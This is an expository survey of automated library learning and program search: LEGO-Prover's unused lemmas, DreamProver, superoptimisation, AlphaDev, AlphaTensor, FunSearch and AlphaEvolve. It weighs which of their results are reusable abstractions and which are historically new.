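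The system babble, also from 2023, handles programs that do the same thing but are written differently. If one program doubles a number with `(+ z z)` and another with `(* 2 z)`, a method that compares their structure will miss that they are equivalent. babble takes a list of equations, such as x + x = 2x, and looks for patterns that appear after applying them. This lets it find more general abstractions, but a person has to supply the equations, so it relies on more human knowledge of the domain.

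LILO combines Stitch with a language model. The model helps write programs that solve the tasks, Stitch compresses them, and the model then gives each new function a readable name and description. These names help the model as well as human readers, because it can use `drop_last_item` more easily than `fn_27`. But a language model tends to write programs the way people do, which gives Stitch familiar patterns to find.

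The three systems were attempts to make library learning faster, more general or easier to read, and their designers measured them by compression, speed and the number of tasks solved. Those measures would not distinguish a function new to experts from one in a standard library, so a system could improve on all of them while rediscovering `fold` with less computation.

### LEGO-Prover's unused lemmas

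A language model can also write the reusable pieces itself. LEGO-Prover (2024) does this for mathematical proofs. It collects lemmas, which are proved statements that later proofs can cite. A lemma about any numbers a and b is much like a function with two parameters, and a proof cites it for particular values the way a program calls a function.

LEGO-Prover has two parts, both of which prompt a language model. The prover breaks a problem into steps, asks for lemmas that might help, retrieves some from the library, and writes a proof for the proof-checking program Isabelle. The evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas and to rewrite existing ones in more useful forms. The system learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Its designers reported that it solved more competition problems than a simpler method, and they credited the growing library for the improvement.

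In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether a theorem prover's proofs used its library of learned lemmas. They examined the published logs of the final, successful attempts at 495 problems from four sets. Only 1,233 of the lemmas, about 6%, were given to the prover in those attempts. Only one appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. When lemmas were matched by name alone, six appeared in two solutions each, and none appeared in more.

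The logs do not show whether the evolver reused lemmas while making new ones, or whether a lemma served as a model for a similar proof without being copied. To test for any benefit from sharing, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a version in which each problem had its own library. This version solved one problem fewer than the full system. The experiment used only 12 problems and two trials, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

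TroVE, a system that collects helper functions in Python for solving mathematics questions, also rarely reused what it learned. It learned 15 functions over 3,201 questions, but correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, for a total of three times. Researchers who examined this suspected that it was partly because the questions were so varied that Python's existing libraries already covered most of what they had in common. A system can't learn a useful library from tasks that share no structure beyond what it starts with.

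*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up, reran LEGO-Prover with three newer models and looked more closely at indirect reuse. The team measured how much of each lemma survived in a solution, allowing for changes and inserted text. They compared lemmas that the prover had received with lemmas from the same library that it had not. Received lemmas left more traces in single solutions, but the difference disappeared when the team counted only lemmas that left traces in two or more solutions. The prover was using its lemmas, but each one was too specific to help with a second problem.

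That left the question of why LEGO-Prover had seemed to do better than Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for a proof directly. The original comparison gave both methods the same number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt involves more steps, and the evolver runs alongside it. Using the price of the model calls as a stand-in for computing, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that a LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

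With equal attempts on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover using GPT-4o solved 29.3% and Draft-Sketch-Prove 23.1%. With equal spending, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Using o3-mini on a tenth of the problems, LEGO-Prover led 27.8% to 19.4% with equal attempts but trailed 15.3% to 19.4% with equal spending. GPT-4o mini was cheap enough to run on the complete test set, where LEGO-Prover trailed 25.8% to 35.9% even with equal attempts.

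The subsets were small (a fifth of the test set is about 49 problems) and price is an imperfect measure of computing, so the exact figures for the two more expensive models are somewhat uncertain. But the results all point the same way, and the lack of reuse is independent evidence for them. If proofs hardly ever reuse the lemmas, the library can't be what makes the system better. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommended leaving the refactoring to a symbolic method, as LILO does, and reporting both reuse and how much computing was used in future work.

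This evidence is a reason not to assume that a growing store of functions or lemmas is a useful library, because a lemma that helps with only one proof is just part of that solution. It doesn't count against DreamCoder, whose library functions call one another and whose performance drops sharply in some domains without them.

### DreamProver's transferable lemmas

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim in *DreamProver* to have fixed the problem. Xujie Si, a senior author, also co-wrote both critiques of LEGO-Prover, and the design addresses their main complaint. DreamProver uses DreamCoder's wake-sleep cycle. In the wake phase, it tries to prove about 100 training theorems in one area of mathematics, breaking the hard ones into smaller theorems. In the sleep phase, it groups the smaller theorems by meaning and asks a language model for general lemmas that would help prove each group. It then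 removes duplicates and the lemmas it uses least, which keeps the library below 100 lemmas. After five cycles, it applies the library to new theorems.

DreamProver reuses learned lemmas far more than LEGO-Prover did. Its libraries for inequalities, number theory and combinatorics together contained 155 lemmas, and proofs of the test theorems used 83 of them. Of the 167 test theorems that DreamProver proved with GPT-5.3-Codex, 118 used at least one learned lemma. Because the lemmas came from separate training problems, even a single use on a test theorem shows some transfer.

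Most of the repeated use came from inequalities, where 35 lemmas accounted for 93 uses in the test proofs. This makes sense, since a handful of standard inequalities can settle many problems. In number theory, 29 lemmas accounted for 37 uses, so at least 21 occurred only once. In combinatorics, 19 lemmas accounted for 23 uses, so at least 15 occurred only once.

Zhang and colleagues report that DreamProver generated 48% fewer tokens than Hilbert, a rival system that also breaks theorems into parts. This figure leaves out the tokens DreamProver used to learn its libraries, which they list separately. With those included, DreamProver's total is almost exactly the same as Hilbert's. This estimate multiplies the reported averages by the number of problems and assumes 100 training problems in each area. In combinatorics, where the tokens used for learning are spread over only 43 test problems,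 DreamProver uses about 43% more tokens than Hilbert. More test problems would improve the comparison for DreamProver, because it only has to learn each library once.

DreamProver proved 167 of 303 theorems, while Hilbert proved 122 using roughly the same number of tokens. Unlike LEGO-Prover's, its advantage therefore remains after correcting for the number of tokens generated. This correction is incomplete because DreamProver's models also have to read the library each time they use it, and the figures leave that reading out. Hilbert also gets part of its text from Goedel-Prover-V2, a much smaller specialist model, whose tokens should take less compute to generate. The comparisons with ordinary language models are even less evenly matched. GPT-5.3-Codex on its own got 32 tries at each theorem, but on the inequality problems it generated only about half as much text as DreamProver did.

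A test on the 154 inequality problems gives better evidence that the library itself helps. DreamProver proved 104 of them with its library. The same proving procedure, which breaks theorems into parts, proved 55 without a library. GPT-5.3-Codex alone proved 56, so breaking theorems into parts seems to have added nothing until the system had good lemmas to use. With a library made without grouping the theorems or refining the lemmas over several cycles, the system proved only 53. The version without a library did not get the extra tokens that DreamProver had spent on training, which amounted to over a third of what it spent on the tests. It is hard to believe that those tokens would have nearly doubled the score, but settling the question would require giving them to the version without a library.

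However, the lemmas are generally not new. Zhang and colleagues describe them as typically well-known theorems. The inequality library contains the inequalities of Schur, Hölder and Nesbitt, and the number theory library contains Fermat's little theorem and Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The method encourages this, because a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics will naturally suggest theorems that already have names. Before grouping the smaller theorems, DreamProver asks a model to describe each one, including which relevant theorems could help prove it. It then asks a model for a lemma that fits the group.

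One of the less familiar entries in the geometry library concerns a triangle with the feet of two altitudes marked, and relates distances from a point on a line through two midpoints. It looks like a step from a particular olympiad problem and may not appear in any textbook in that form. But Zhang and colleagues offer it as an example of the library's quality and variety, and don't claim it was new to geometers.

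## What counts as a new solution

Whether a lemma or a program counts as new depends on who it is supposed to be new to. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative, or psychologically new, if whoever produced it had not had it before, even if others had. An idea is H-creative, or historically new, if nobody had had it before. DreamCoder's `fold` was P-creative but not H-creative, because functional programmers had known it for decades.

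Anyone who claims that a system has found a new solution has to say what is new about it. A program can be a new instance of a known method, such as the first selection sort for a particular processor, or it can contain a new method that people could apply to other problems. Almost any long program is a historically new instance, because nobody has written exactly those lines before, so this kind of novelty matters little by itself. Boden's definition of creativity requires an idea to be valuable as well as novel.

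### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden describes three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not connected, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted set of rules, such as a musical style or a theory of molecules, and finds things that the rules allow but nobody had reached. Transformational creativity changes the rules. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

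A person could check whether a program is combinational, exploratory or transformational. It is combinational if a reader can trace its parts to earlier programs but can't find one that joined them. The parts have to be larger than single instructions, since every program combines instructions. To separate exploration from transformation, someone has to write down the rules that programmers were following. The program is exploratory if those rules could have generated it, and transformational if producing it required changing a rule first.

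The check gives clear answers only when people agree on the rules. The three-primitive list language can't double a number, so adding multiplication to it would pass as a transformation, though a trivial one. Boden concedes that any rule change, however small, makes something newly possible. She would count superficial changes as exploration and leave the rest to judgment.

If a search system has a fixed search space, everything it finds was in that space from the start, so it can explore the space but not break its own rules. It might still break the rules that human programmers follow, because they tend to use a small part of what a language allows.

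### A sign function in four instructions

Superoptimisation is the search for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that computes a given function. The name comes from a program that Massalin described in *Superoptimizer* (1987). The program takes a piece of machine code and a list of permitted instructions, then tries sequences of those instructions, shortest first, until one computes the same function.

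Massalin's first version compared programs by turning them into logical formulas. It tested about 40 programs a second, which was only fast enough to find sequences of up to three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a few chosen inputs and tested 50,000 a second. For the sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. Nearly every wrong program fails on at least one of these. Programs that passed were tested on every integer from −1024 to 1024, and Massalin then checked the result by hand.

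A C compiler of the time translated the sign function into nine instructions for Motorola's 68020 processor. Massalin says that programmers typically needed eight and clever ones could manage six, using comparisons and conditional jumps. The superoptimiser found a version with four instructions and no jumps:

```
add.l   d0,d0     d0 + d0
subx.l  d1,d1     d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l  d0        0 - d0 - carry
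addx.l  d1,d1     d1 + d1 + carry
```

The number x starts in the register `d0`, and its sign ends up in `d1`. The carry is a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed its register. Negative numbers begin with a 1 in binary, so doubling a negative number pushes that 1 out of the register into the carry.

| After | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
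| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The second instruction subtracts both `d1` and the carry from `d1`, which leaves minus the carry whatever `d1` held before. The third instruction computes a number that the program never uses. It is there only to set the carry when x is not zero, so that the last instruction can distinguish 7 from 0.

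The program also works for the most negative number a 32-bit register can hold, −2,147,483,648, which is far outside the range Massalin tested. Doubling it leaves 0 in `d0`, as if x had been zero, but the carry is still 1 when the third instruction runs, so the answer is −1.

This program counts as exploration under the processor's rules, since all four instructions were in the manual. It surprised people because programs that treat three cases differently conventionally test which case applies, and this one does not. Whether it was historically new is less certain. Massalin compared it with what compilers and programmers usually produced, which shows that it beat ordinary practice but not that no assembly programmer had ever written it.

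The length of the shortest program depends on the processor. Four instructions are the minimum on the 68000 family, but Massalin found a three-instruction version for the Intel 8086. One 8086 instruction fills a second register with copies of a number's sign bit, replacing the first two steps above.

### AlphaDev's one missing instruction

AlphaDev, a system from Google DeepMind, used reinforcement learning to search for short sorting routines. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess and Go. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) set the search up as a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program and adds one assembly instruction per move. After each move, an evaluator runs the unfinished program on test lists and awards a score for getting items into the right places, with a penalty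 for length or measured running time. A neural network estimates which moves are promising from the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory. A tree search then tries out continuations before choosing a move.

The network was given no human programs, but people chose the instructions it could use and ruled out many moves, for instance by allowing the program to read and write each memory location only once.

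The human benchmarks were sorting networks, which are fixed series of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. AlphaDev found a 17-instruction program for sorting three items, compared with 18 instructions for the benchmark. Its program for four items matched the benchmark at 28 instructions, and its program for five items had 42, compared with 46.

Mankowitz and colleagues traced savings to two patterns, the "swap move" and the "copy move". The swap move appears in the routine for three items, A, B and C. The first step puts B and C in order, so B is no larger than C. The usual routine then finds the smallest of all three, while AlphaDev's routine finds only the smaller of A and B, which must be the same number.

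Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, showed that this change amounts to deleting one `mov`, an instruction that copies a number between registers, from the assembly code. The deleted instruction copied the smaller of A and C into a register that already held A. Later instructions overwrote that register unless the copied number was less than B, in which case it had to be A, which the register already held.

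The copy move comes from routines for sorting eight items. At one point the standard network takes the larger of B and the smallest of A, C and D. Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least as large as the smaller of A and C, so AlphaDev's version leaves D out and saves an instruction.

AlphaDev also found routines for lists whose length can vary. The benchmark for up to four items checks the length and runs a separate sorting network for each case. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three items and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it in order. This program ran about 5% faster than the benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues call it a completely different approach, but insertion sort also works by placing one more item into a list that is already in order, so the program is better described as a new instance of a known method.

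### How much faster, and faster than what

Engineers translated AlphaDev's routines into C++ and added them to libc++, a widely used standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 70% on lists of five items and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000. The gain on long lists is small because a large sort does most of its work splitting the list and calls these routines only on the short pieces that result.

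The 70% is relative to the library's old code. Mankowitz and colleagues credit it partly to the swap move and partly to removing branches, the points where a processor has to choose which instructions to run next. Programmers already knew how to write sorting networks without branches, and the 18-instruction benchmark was one of these. In *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), the company mimicry measured 10.07 nanoseconds for the old library's three-item sort and 1.88 for AlphaDev's. Saving one instruction in 18 can't account for a fivefold difference, so most of it must have come from removing the branches.

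Some programs did not benefit from the new routines. Tunney wrote a sorting function that used them for short lists, then replaced them with plain insertion sort. The simpler version was about 7% faster on one Intel desktop.

Mankowitz and colleagues also stated that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three items, based on an exhaustive search of roughly 10^32 programs that took over three days. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, responded with two shorter programs, one with 14 instructions and a loop, and one with 15 instructions and no branches. The 15-instruction program makes three comparisons, combines the results into a number, and uses that number to look up where each item belongs.

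The 15-instruction program is correct only for unsigned numbers. It takes the result of each comparison from the carry flag, which reflects an unsigned comparison, so a negative number counts as a very large one. Given 1, −1, 2, the code as Neri printed it would return 1, 2, −1. The looping program handles negative numbers, and it is enough to refute the claim as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it.

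Neri's third program is ordinary C++ that compiles to 18 instructions. AlphaDev's routine is one instruction shorter but took 6% to 29% longer on the machines he tried. Neri doesn't claim to have invented his program, since somebody had very likely written it before.

mimicry, which sells tools for this sort of search, also used lookup tables. Its engineers treated sorting as the problem of working out each item's final position, then had the company's software find instructions for it. They got down to 14 instructions for unsigned numbers and nine with instructions that process several numbers at once. For signed numbers with ordinary instructions they needed 17, the same as AlphaDev. They point out that AlphaDev could not have found such solutions, because its instruction list only let it compare items and move them. Measured against AlphaDev's rules, the lookup table is a transformation,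 and people made it. Measured against programming in general, it combines two old techniques.

AlphaDev's claim does hold up once it includes the restrictions. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) built an enumerative search for branchless sorting programs that use the same kinds of instruction. For three items they found a minimum of 11 instructions, or 17 with the six that load and store the numbers. For four items they proved a minimum of 20, or 28 with the eight for loading and storing. AlphaDev had failed to beat the human benchmark of 28 because no shorter program of that form exists.

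On a standard laptop, the search found a three-item program in 97 milliseconds and a five-item program in 11 minutes. AlphaDev had taken six minutes for three items and about 17 hours for five on Google's specialised processors. There were 5,602 shortest programs for three items, but they used only 23 different sets of instructions, so most were the same program with steps reordered or registers renamed.

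The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaDev. Ullrich and Hack knew what AlphaDev had found, and they built knowledge of sorting into their search, such as a score for how many orderings of the list were still possible at each point. Their fastest times also come from a setting that may discard some of the shortest programs. None of the general-purpose synthesisers they tried could produce a program that sorts four items. Still, Ullrich and Hack's results suggest that AlphaDev's discoveries did not depend on learning. Mankowitz and colleagues also matched AlphaDev on three, four and five items, with less computing, by making random edits to a good human sorting network. The same method failed when it began with an empty program, and it did worse than AlphaDev on routines with branches.

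Neri, Tunney and mimicry responded with new code or new measurements, but none of them pointed to an earlier routine that saves an instruction the way the swap move does. Until someone does, it is reasonable to treat the 17-instruction program as historically new, although it is still a sorting network with one instruction removed.

### Why mathematicians count multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. If the first matrix has a1 and a2 in its top row, and the second has b2 and b4 in its right-hand column, the top right entry of the product is a1b2 + a2b4. A 2 by 2 product has four entries, and the usual method takes two multiplications for each, or eight in total.

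In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He computes the top right entry as a1(b2 − b4) + (a1 + a2)b4, which gives the same answer because the two a1b4 terms cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but he can reuse both products in other entries.

Strassen's method needs more additions than the usual one, but it is worthwhile when the matrix entries are themselves matrices rather than single numbers. For example, a program can divide a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix into a 4 by 4 grid of 256 by 256 blocks. Adding two blocks takes 65,536 additions, while multiplying them in the usual way takes about 16.8 million multiplications. The program can then divide each block in the same way, down to single numbers.

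Applied recursively, a scheme that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with R multiplications needs R^5 multiplications for 1024 by 1024 matrices. For N by N matrices, the work grows as N raised to the power log_4 R. The usual method has R = 64. Strassen's method, applied twice, has R = 7 × 7 = 49 and needs about 282 million multiplications for the 1024 by 1024 case. Removing one more multiplication, so that R = 48, would reduce the total to about 255 million, a saving of about 10%.

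### From 49 to 48

AlphaTensor, another DeepMind system based on AlphaZero, searched for such schemes by playing a game. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) represents the task of multiplying two matrices as a three-dimensional block of numbers called a tensor. In each move, the player specifies one multiplication by choosing a sum of entries from the first matrix, a sum from the second, and where to add their product. The game subtracts that contribution from the tensor, and the player wins by reaching all zeros, which also proves that the scheme is correct. The player loses a point for every move, so the winning game with the highest score has the fewest multiplications.

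AlphaTensor trained partly on its own games and partly on artificial puzzles. Fawzi and colleagues made these puzzles by adding up random moves and training the network to recover them. AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme, which was new to AlphaTensor but already known to people. It then found a scheme for 4 by 4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications.

That scheme works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. An unwanted term that appears twice cancels out, but in ordinary arithmetic it would stay in the answer. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor got no lower than 49 multiplications for this size, though it reduced the count for multiplying 4 by 5 and 5 by 5 matrices from 80 to 76.

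In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its evolutionary system AlphaEvolve had found a scheme with 48 multiplications. The scheme works for matrices of ordinary numbers, but its coefficients are complex, meaning they involve the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the scheme was no immediate help for such matrices.

The restriction lasted about a month. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) gives a version whose coefficients are all fractions. Dumas and Pernet report that it is valid in any number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. They found it by applying a symmetry of matrix multiplication to the complex scheme.

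### Forty-eight multiplications in 1968

A search for prior art would turn up a method with 48 multiplications that is older than Strassen's. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published a trick that rests on this identity:

x1y1 + x2y2 = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) − x1x2 − y1y2

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but two of them can be reused. x1x2 involves only the first matrix, so the program can compute it once for a row and use it for every entry in that row. The same goes for y1y2 and the columns of the second matrix. Each entry in a 4 by 4 product is a sum of four terms, or two pairs, and each pair needs one multiplication that can't be reused, so the 16 entries need 32. The reusable multiplications add 16, two for each of the four rows and four columns, which makes 48 in total. In 1970, Waksman reduced the total to 46 for number systems that allow division by 2.

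Neither method helps with large matrices. Multiplying out the right-hand side of the identity gives y2x2 where the left-hand side has x2y2. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the entries can't be blocks. A program can use the trick on single numbers at the bottom level but not at the levels above, and the large savings come from repeating a method at every level.

So the description "the first 4 by 4 method with fewer than 49 multiplications" is false. For entries that need not commute, AlphaTensor's result was new in arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaEvolve's was new in number systems that include the complex numbers, and Dumas and Pernet's was new with fractional coefficients. A description that omits one of these conditions credits the scheme with something others had already done or something it can't do.

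A prior-art test also needs a rule for when two schemes are the same. Rearranging a scheme produces many trivial variants, so Fawzi and colleagues counted two schemes as different only if no symmetry turns one into the other. By that rule, AlphaTensor found over 14,000 different schemes with 49 multiplications, where mathematicians had known one. By the same rule, the version that Dumas and Pernet found is equivalent to the complex scheme, although it is useful because a program can run it without complex arithmetic. Boden mentions a stricter test from patent law, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the field. A new pair of coefficients would rarely pass that test.

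Fawzi and colleagues give a single general algorithm for multiplying matrices, with gaps for the coefficients. The usual method, Strassen's and AlphaTensor's are all this algorithm with different coefficients. The systems found better parameters for an abstraction people had already written, and none of their schemes organises the computation in a new way.

### What people reused

All three cases produced solutions. The superoptimiser and AlphaDev also led to small abstractions, but a person had to notice and extract the pattern each time.

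Massalin saw the same short sequences recur in different results. The pair `add.l` and `subx.l`, which extracts a number's sign, appeared in both the sign function and the absolute-value function. Another, which selects one of two values depending on a third, appeared in the minimum and maximum functions. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such patterns, but the superoptimiser itself kept no such list for later searches to build on. Massalin thought the most interesting result was a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions relate, rather than any of the programs.

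Programmers also used the results. Massalin used the superoptimiser while writing a version of the C library's printing function that was only 500 bytes long, and suggested that compilers could store the short sequences to replace longer ones. Granlund and Kenner later brought superoptimisation to a mainstream compiler (*Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*).

The swap move became a function in libc++, `__partially_sorted_swap`, which puts three items in order on the assumption that the last two already are. Tunney's translation of the library code calls it once in the routine for three items and three times in the routine for five. The engineers who reverse-engineered AlphaDev's assembly wrote and named the function, and AlphaDev could not add it to its own list of moves. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reuses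 AlphaDev's finished routines inside merge sort and quicksort, and reports a speed-up of about 1.5 times for quicksort on arrays that were already sorted.

The matrix schemes were reusable from the start because mathematicians already had a recursive method that could use them. Fawzi and colleagues combined AlphaTensor's schemes to set records for more than 70 larger sizes. They also trained one network on many sizes at once and found that what it learned on some sizes helped with others. Whatever it learned remains in the network's weights, and nobody has named it or turned it into code a programmer could call.

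## What evolving code with language models has produced

In code evolution, a language model rewrites the text of earlier programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the scores guide which programs the system keeps and shows to the model next. A single edit can change a number, add a loop or replace the whole method, whereas AlphaTensor could only fill in the coefficients of an algorithm that people had already written. Code evolution also has more room to find abstractions than AlphaDev or AlphaTensor had, because the model can define a new function in any program it writes.

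### FunSearch's loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Their main test was the cap set problem. Its two-dimensional version uses a grid of nine points, whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, counting lines that leave one edge of the grid and continue from the opposite edge. The maximum is four. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows the maximum.

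Each run begins with a seed program that people wrote. For cap sets, most of it is a fixed skeleton, which gives every point a priority and then adds points from the highest priority down, skipping any that would complete a line. Only the function `priority` can change. In the seed, it returns the same number for every point. If ties go to the point that comes first in counting order, the program builds the set of all points with no coordinate equal to 2, which has 4 points in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

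FunSearch builds each prompt from two programs in its archive, favouring high scores and short code. It labels the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the other `priority_v1`, then adds the first line of a function called `priority_v2` for the language model to complete. The model's weights stay fixed throughout the run, so it can use what the search has learned only through the prompt.

The evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the set the program builds. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores in the archive, which is divided into separate populations called islands. Every so often, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a copy of a good program on a surviving island. This keeps one early success from dominating the search.

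The skeleton can produce any cap set, since a priority function that ranks all the members of a set first will build that set. But every program uses the greedy method that people chose, which takes the highest-ranked option at each step. The search only supplies the function that ranks the options.

### The 512-point set and what people read in the code

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. This was an early case of a language model contributing to a new mathematical result. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs reached 512, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

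The supplement also reports tests of which parts of the system mattered, using the related problem of finding admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The full system found a complete set in two of five runs. It never did so without the skeleton, or when the model was given only the initial prompt and no earlier programs. When random code edits replaced the language model, the sets found were still at least 240 vectors short of complete after more than 50 million programs.

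Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the program that generates the 512-point set and found that it checks whether the same digit appears at matching positions from the two ends of a point's coordinates. This suggested a construction based on reflections, which they worked out by hand. Parts of the construction resemble the Hill cap, a previously known set of 112 points in six dimensions.

The FunSearch team learned more from a program for admissible sets. Mathematicians measure how quickly cap sets grow by taking the nth root of the largest size in n dimensions, so 512 points in eight dimensions gives about 2.181. The limit of this number as n grows is called the capacity, and mathematicians had used admissible sets to show that it is at least 2.2180. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised this bound to 2.2184. The team noticed that the program generating the set treated its twelve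 coordinates as four groups of three, and confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. The team then restricted later searches to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made larger problems manageable and raised the bound to 2.220, a further gain about four times as large as the first.

The symmetry is the closest thing to an abstraction in this work, since it applies to admissible sets of several sizes. It was implicit in the program, and people had to recognise it, define it and build it into the next search, much as engineers had to extract AlphaDev's swap move.

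FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual rule puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. On one standard distribution of item sizes, the usual rule used 3.90% more bins than necessary, while FunSearch's rules used an average of 0.44% more over ten runs. FunSearch's rules are easy to deploy because they are ordinary code, but each one only fills in the same missing part of a packing method that people supplied.

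### AlphaEvolve in data centres and mathematics

AlphaEvolve applies the same loop to complete programs. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. The faster Gemini Flash generates most of the candidates, and the stronger Gemini Pro handles changes where quality matters more. AlphaEvolve used this loop to find a scheme for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

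AlphaEvolve's most valuable practical result may be a rule for assigning jobs to Google's servers. Qubit's *Hatékonyabbá tette a Google szervereit az AlphaEvolve* (2025), a Hungarian news report, relays Google's claim that the rule had been in use for over a year and had freed 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Peran and colleagues also report a 23% speed-up in a routine used to train Gemini.

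Most of the mathematical gains were small. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future*, reports that AlphaEvolve packed 11 hexagons of side 1 into a larger hexagon of side 3.931, down from 3.943 in the previous best known packing. AlphaEvolve also lowered the upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports that AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each. Ramsey numbers measure how large a network has to be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

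In its new packing, AlphaEvolve tilted the hexagons at different angles, where the earlier packing had kept them aligned. Mathematicians have used tilted shapes in packings for decades, so Buntz goes too far in thinking the result shows a capacity for novel design beyond remixing training data.

Outsiders can check a packing by measuring it, but not the savings in Google's data centres. Peran and colleagues complain that independent researchers have no access to the production results, and they want claims from closed systems labelled as such. They also want open systems to report the results of all their runs, since only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs produced its best result.

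### Teams of agents and quantum circuits

In November 2026, Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI reported a search for quantum algorithms that use fewer computing resources. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), several independent teams of agents based on Gemini 4 worked on each problem. An idea could enter a shared notebook only after the proof checker Lean had verified it. Every four hours, agents from different teams compared proposals.

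The proofs were necessary because no existing machine could run the circuits. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports that the agents wrote both the programs and the proofs, and that Lean checked that each program did its job within the stated resources. For most of the problems, resource use was measured as the number of error-protected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a resource-intensive quantum operation. Resource use fell by a factor of 11.8 for a nuclear fusion simulation and 290 for a routine that computes arcsine.

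The arcsine routine is reusable, since many quantum algorithms use it to load numbers into a quantum state. But those algorithms already called an arcsine routine, so the agents found a much more efficient implementation of an existing abstraction. The figures are Google's own estimates. Infobae also reports that the researchers credit the results to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and to how they designed the teams.

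### What changes during a run

Sceptics claim that these systems mostly retune and recombine known code within a search space that people designed. Final scores can't settle this, because a better score could come from a new method or from better parameter values in a known one.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 complete runs of four open systems, using five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 iterations. EvoTrace stores every program with its parents, its score and the prompt that produced it. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can restart a run from any point with something changed.

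The team used a language model to label about 10,500 edits with one or more of nine types:

| Type of edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | Part of a routine that keeps its role |
| Composition | A new component joins the existing ones |
| Architectural change | A different approach replaces a core part |
| Efficiency | The same results at a lower cost |
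| External dependency | An outside library comes in or goes out |
| Bug fix | A defect |
| Pruning | A part disappears |
| Refactor | The code's organisation, with the same behaviour |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit. Architectural changes made up about a tenth of the edits but were more likely than others to improve the score, with an odds ratio of 1.55. At that ratio, if other edits improved the score 20% of the time, architectural changes would do so about 28% of the time. One architectural change replaced a search through many possible graph sizes with a formula that gave the size directly.

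The highest odds ratio, 3.58, was for external dependencies. In the example Pelleriti and colleagues give, the program imports JAX and Optax, two libraries for numerical optimisation. Abstractions helped here, but people had written them. The figure is also unreliable, because it is based on only 104 edits and this was the one label on which the language model agreed poorly with a human labeller.

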